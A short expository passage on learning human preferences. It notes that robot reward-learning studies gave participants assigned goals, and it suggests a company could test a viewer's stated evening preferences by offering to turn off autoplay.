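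In both robot studies, the researchers told participants what to aim for, such as keeping the cup upright and away from the laptop. This let them check the learned reward against a known one, but the studies therefore tested how well people convey an assigned goal. The woman may not have decided what she wants from her evenings before the company asks, and the wording of the question may influence her answer. The company could test her answers by letting her act on them. If she says she prefers the news and an early night, it could offer to turn off autoplay after ten and see whether she accepts and keeps the setting.
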